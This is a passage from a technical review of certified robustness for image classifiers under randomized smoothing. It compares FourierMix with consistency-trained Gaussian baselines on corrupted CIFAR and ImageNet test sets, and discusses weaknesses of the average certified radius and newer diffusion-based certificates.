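P(f) is the amplitude of the clean image at frequency f, limited to a fixed range, so the pattern is stronger at frequencies where the image is strong. The exponent α controls how quickly the amplitude falls with distance from the centre. At a frequency 3 steps from the centre, the denominator is 4^α, which halves the amplitude if α is 0.5 and divides it by 64 if α is 3. The phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall, are random. The last step scales the pattern to length 8, 10 or 12 and adds it to the image.

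The suite combines 16 centre frequencies, 4 spreads and 3 severities, giving 192 test sets each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test sets can be downloaded from the *FourierMix* repository. For comparison, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9. The patterns therefore have a smaller ℓ2 norm than the noise used to train the networks, though they are concentrated on fewer frequencies.

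With α at 2 or 3, the average certified radius (ACR) dips sharply for corruptions centred on middle frequencies. The curves for different training methods cross, so the best method depends on the frequency. A tester who expects a particular corruption, such as mist on a lens, can use the matching part of the suite instead of relying on an average over the whole suite.

### How FourierMix works

FourierMix is the training method that Sun, Mehra and colleagues designed to correct the bias towards high frequencies. It changes every frequency of a training image in similar proportion. To make one altered copy, it follows these steps:

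1. Use a Fourier transform to split the image into an amplitude and a phase for each frequency.
2. Multiply each amplitude by a random factor. At the mildest of five levels the factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and at the strongest between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. Shift each phase by a random amount, up to 15° at the mildest level for the CIFAR images and 45° at the strongest. Phase carries most of what makes an object recognisable, so the limit keeps the object intact. Larger ImageNet images tolerate larger shifts.
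4. Reverse the transform, and blend the result with a copy of the original after a random geometric change, such as a rotation.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several times, average the results with random weights, and blend that average with the original.

The full method adds a loss called hierarchical consistency regularisation (HCR), which penalises the network for giving different predictions for different copies of the same image. It starts with three versions of each image, the original and two FourierMix copies, and adds two random draws of Gaussian noise to each, which makes six images. Let M_ij be the network's class probabilities for version j with noise draw i, M_j the average over the two draws, and M the average over all three versions. The loss is:

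L_HCR = average over j of [ λ · KL(M_j ‖ M) + η · average over i of KL(M_ij ‖ M_j) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal. The η term makes predictions agree across noise draws, and the λ term makes them agree across versions of the image. On CIFAR-10, λ is 40 and η is 10. Training minimises this loss plus the ordinary classification loss on noisy copies of the original image.

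For example, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under one noise draw and 0.5 under the other. The average is 0.7, and the two divergences from it are 0.116 and 0.087, so the η term adds about 0.10η to the loss. The term would be zero if both draws gave 0.9, but also if both gave 0.1, so the network still needs the classification loss to learn which class is correct.

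### Separating consistency from augmentation

In the main comparison, FourierMix with HCR reaches an mACR of 0.460 on CIFAR-10-C, 27% higher than the 0.363 for Gaussian training. But the two methods differ in both their training images and their loss. A simpler baseline keeps Gaussian training and adds only a consistency loss between noisy copies of the original image.

| Test set | Gaussian training | Gaussian with consistency | Best FourierMix version | Share of the gain that consistency alone achieves |
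|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.363 | 0.439 | 0.460 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10-C̄ | 0.314 | 0.393 | 0.419 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.169 | 0.232 | 0.261 | 68% |
| CIFAR-100-C̄ | 0.130 | 0.196 | 0.227 | 68% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.256 | 0.395 | 0.399 | 97% |
| ImageNet-C̄ | 0.266 | 0.395 | 0.413 | 88% |

Applying a consistency loss to noise alone achieves at least two thirds of the gain on every test set, and nearly all of it on ImageNet-C. Similarly, a well-chosen simple baseline was hard to beat among methods without certificates. FourierMix without a consistency loss reached only 0.388 on CIFAR-10-C, a gain of 0.025. That figure may understate the value of the augmentation, because the augmented runs added Gaussian noise to only half of the training images.

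On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets in the table, the simple baseline also matches or beats the other augmentation methods. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, scored 0.437 on CIFAR-10-C with HCR, against 0.439 for Gaussian training with consistency. But on the CIFAR-100 test sets, AugMix with HCR beat the baseline, 0.249 to 0.232 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.211 to 0.196 on CIFAR-100-C̄. FACT, which mixes the amplitude spectra of two training images, scored 0.410 on CIFAR-10-C with a consistency loss. AutoAugment scored slightly higher than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10-C, at 0.372 against 0.363, but lower on CIFAR-10-C̄, at 0.304 against 0.314. Sun, Mehra and colleagues suspect that AutoAugment's alterations resemble the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which is a good reason to test on more than one suite.

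FourierMix still leads where its design would predict:

| Test set and method | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: Gaussian with consistency | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10-C: FourierMix with HCR | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-100-C: Gaussian with consistency | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.167 |
| CIFAR-100-C: FourierMix with HCR | 0.307 | 0.278 | 0.199 |
| ImageNet-C: Gaussian with consistency | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
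| ImageNet-C: FourierMix with HCR | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the lead at low frequencies is 0.038, and the two methods are nearly equal at high ones. On ImageNet-C, FourierMix gains a little at low frequencies and loses about as much at high ones. It raises the ACR from 0.013 to about 0.04 for fog and from 0.039 to about 0.07 for contrast, but these corruptions still remove nearly all the certified robustness.

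FourierMix's larger lead on ImageNet-C̄, 0.413 against 0.395 for the baseline, comes from two of the ten corruptions, brown noise and plasma noise, which both vary slowly across the image. FourierMix with a simpler consistency loss scored 0.544 on brown noise and 0.227 on plasma noise, while the baseline scored 0.395 and 0.113. On the other eight corruptions, the baseline is slightly ahead, averaging 0.430 against 0.421 for FourierMix.

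None of these results has an error bar. The study certified 350 images for each ImageNet corruption and severity. If the certified radii had a standard deviation of 0.5, the ACR for one set of 350 images would have a standard error of 0.027, nearly seven times the gap of 0.004 on ImageNet-C. Comparing methods on the same images and averaging over corruptions reduces the error, but random differences between training runs would remain.

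The ImageNet baseline may also be unusually weak. Its ACR on ordinary images is 0.600, while Sun, Mao and colleagues report 0.733 for Gaussian training at the same noise level. Sun, Mehra and colleagues had removed the input normalisation layer because it improves results on ordinary images but worsens them on corrupted ones. Consistency raised ACR on ordinary images by 0.136 in their study and by 0.089 in that of Sun, Mao and colleagues, so it may help less when the baseline is stronger.

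On CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F, FourierMix with HCR beat AugMix with HCR by an average of 11.8% and 16.0%, respectively. Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that FourierMix does not overfit to these suites, because its formula and the patterns it produces differ from theirs. However, both formulas make larger changes at frequencies where the clean image is stronger, so the suites probably favour FourierMix somewhat. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-C̄ are more independent tests.

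Adapting the network to each corruption at test time slightly lowered the mACR on CIFAR-10-C, from 0.363 to 0.356 with one method and 0.357 with another. A certificate requires a fixed network, so each method adapted the network once on 500 corrupted images, and the network was then frozen.

### What the average certified radius hides

ACR gives much more weight to easy images than to hard ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues calculate that raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image the model already classifies confidently adds about as much to the ACR as correcting a misclassified image by raising its pA from 0 to 0.76.

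An extreme case is a classifier that always returns the same class. On a test set with two equally common classes, it gets half the images right, all with the maximum certified radius of 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, its average certified radius (ACR) is 0.48. A classifier that gets every image right, each with pA = 0.9, has an ACR of only 0.32.

Training methods that raise the ACR often lower accuracy. These are certified accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, meaning the share of images that the network classifies correctly with at least the given radius:

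| Method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.486 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| Gaussian with consistency | 0.547 | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

Consistency lowers accuracy by 5.5 points at radius 0, changes it little at 0.25, and raises it at larger radii. To show how extreme this trade-off can be, Sun, Mao and colleagues discarded the hard images partway through training, sampled the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the network on them. Their method had the highest average certified radius (ACR) of any they tested on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy at radius 0 was only 76.6%.

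The shares in the comparison of consistency and FourierMix may therefore overstate the value of consistency, because they measure it by ACR. The 2022 paper also reports results at a certified radius of 0.25. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-110 reached 53.4% with Gaussian training and 60.3% with FourierMix. On the low-frequency corruptions alone, it reached 44.6% and 52.2%. FourierMix helps at a radius where consistency made almost no difference on ordinary images. The paper does not report this figure for Gaussian training with consistency on corrupted images, so how much of the gain at this radius comes from augmentation is unknown.

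*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports both mACR and mean accuracy at radius 0 on CIFAR-10-C. Its method, CAT-RS, adjusts the training objective for each image according to how confidently the network classifies noisy copies of it, and the paper reports better generalisation to unseen corruptions. In the same paper, SmoothAdv did not improve mean accuracy over Gaussian training, although it raised mACR in the study by Sun, Mehra and colleagues. The two studies differ in their details, but these results are consistent with SmoothAdv mainly enlarging the radii of images the network already classifies correctly.

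### Diffusion denoisers and other later certificates

Many recent smoothed classifiers remove the noise before classifying. Diffusion-denoised smoothing does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and an ordinary pretrained network then classifies it. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the network together count as the base classifier.

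Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoiser itself causes a covariate shift. Its output can be written as:

denoised image = original image + σ × (true noise − estimated noise)

The noise estimate is never perfect, so the network receives images unlike the clean ones in its training data. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the denoised image and the original grew with σ. The proposed remedy is to search for the noise that causes the most harmful denoising errors, then train the network on the resulting images. The paper reports the best certified results to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

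Those are standard test sets, so the results do not show how the method would perform in fog. A denoiser trained on clear photographs might remove some corruptions, leave others in place or replace a faint object with something more familiar. Fog and low contrast are the clearest cases to test, because the smoothing noise can hide a faint object before the denoiser runs. A comparison on CIFAR-10-C should include the same pretrained network without the extra training, to separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of pretraining.

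*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. It certifies 512 uncorrupted images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To save computation, it uses 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image instead of 100,000. At the usual confidence level, this lowers the maximum certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, so its average certified radius (ACR) would not be comparable with most other papers'. The paper reports at least 100 million network evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, which makes a full corruption test impractical.

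If developers know which corruption to expect, they can certify against it. *GSmooth* (2022) adds noise to the parameters of a transformation, such as the strength of a blur, and certifies a range of those parameters instead of a distance in pixel space. This is closer to the guarantee a camera user would want. GSmooth also improved accuracy on most of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions tested, but its certificate covers only the transformations that the developers chose in advance.

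### Reducing the cost of a certified test

Certifying 500 images from each of CIFAR-10-C's 75 test sets, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, takes 3.75 billion network evaluations for one classifier. Much of that computation goes into measuring very large radii precisely, which matters for the average certified radius (ACR) but not for certified accuracy at a modest radius.

With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a lower bound on pA of at least Φ(1) = 0.841. If the true pA is 0.90, a sample of 1,000 copies typically gives a lower bound of about 0.87, which is enough. A sample of this size would usually fail to certify images with a pA between 0.84 and 0.87, but it needs a hundredth of the computation that 100,000 copies would. The tester could use the saved computation to certify more images and train each method several times, which would help more in judging gaps as small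 as those between FourierMix and the simple baseline.

Testers should choose the radius before the test, because a different radius can reverse the ranking of two methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of pA and the best certified accuracy at each of several radii, with σ chosen separately for each radius. For corrupted images, testers should report accuracy on each corruption separately, since good results on brightness and JPEG compression can otherwise hide a near-total loss of accuracy on fog.
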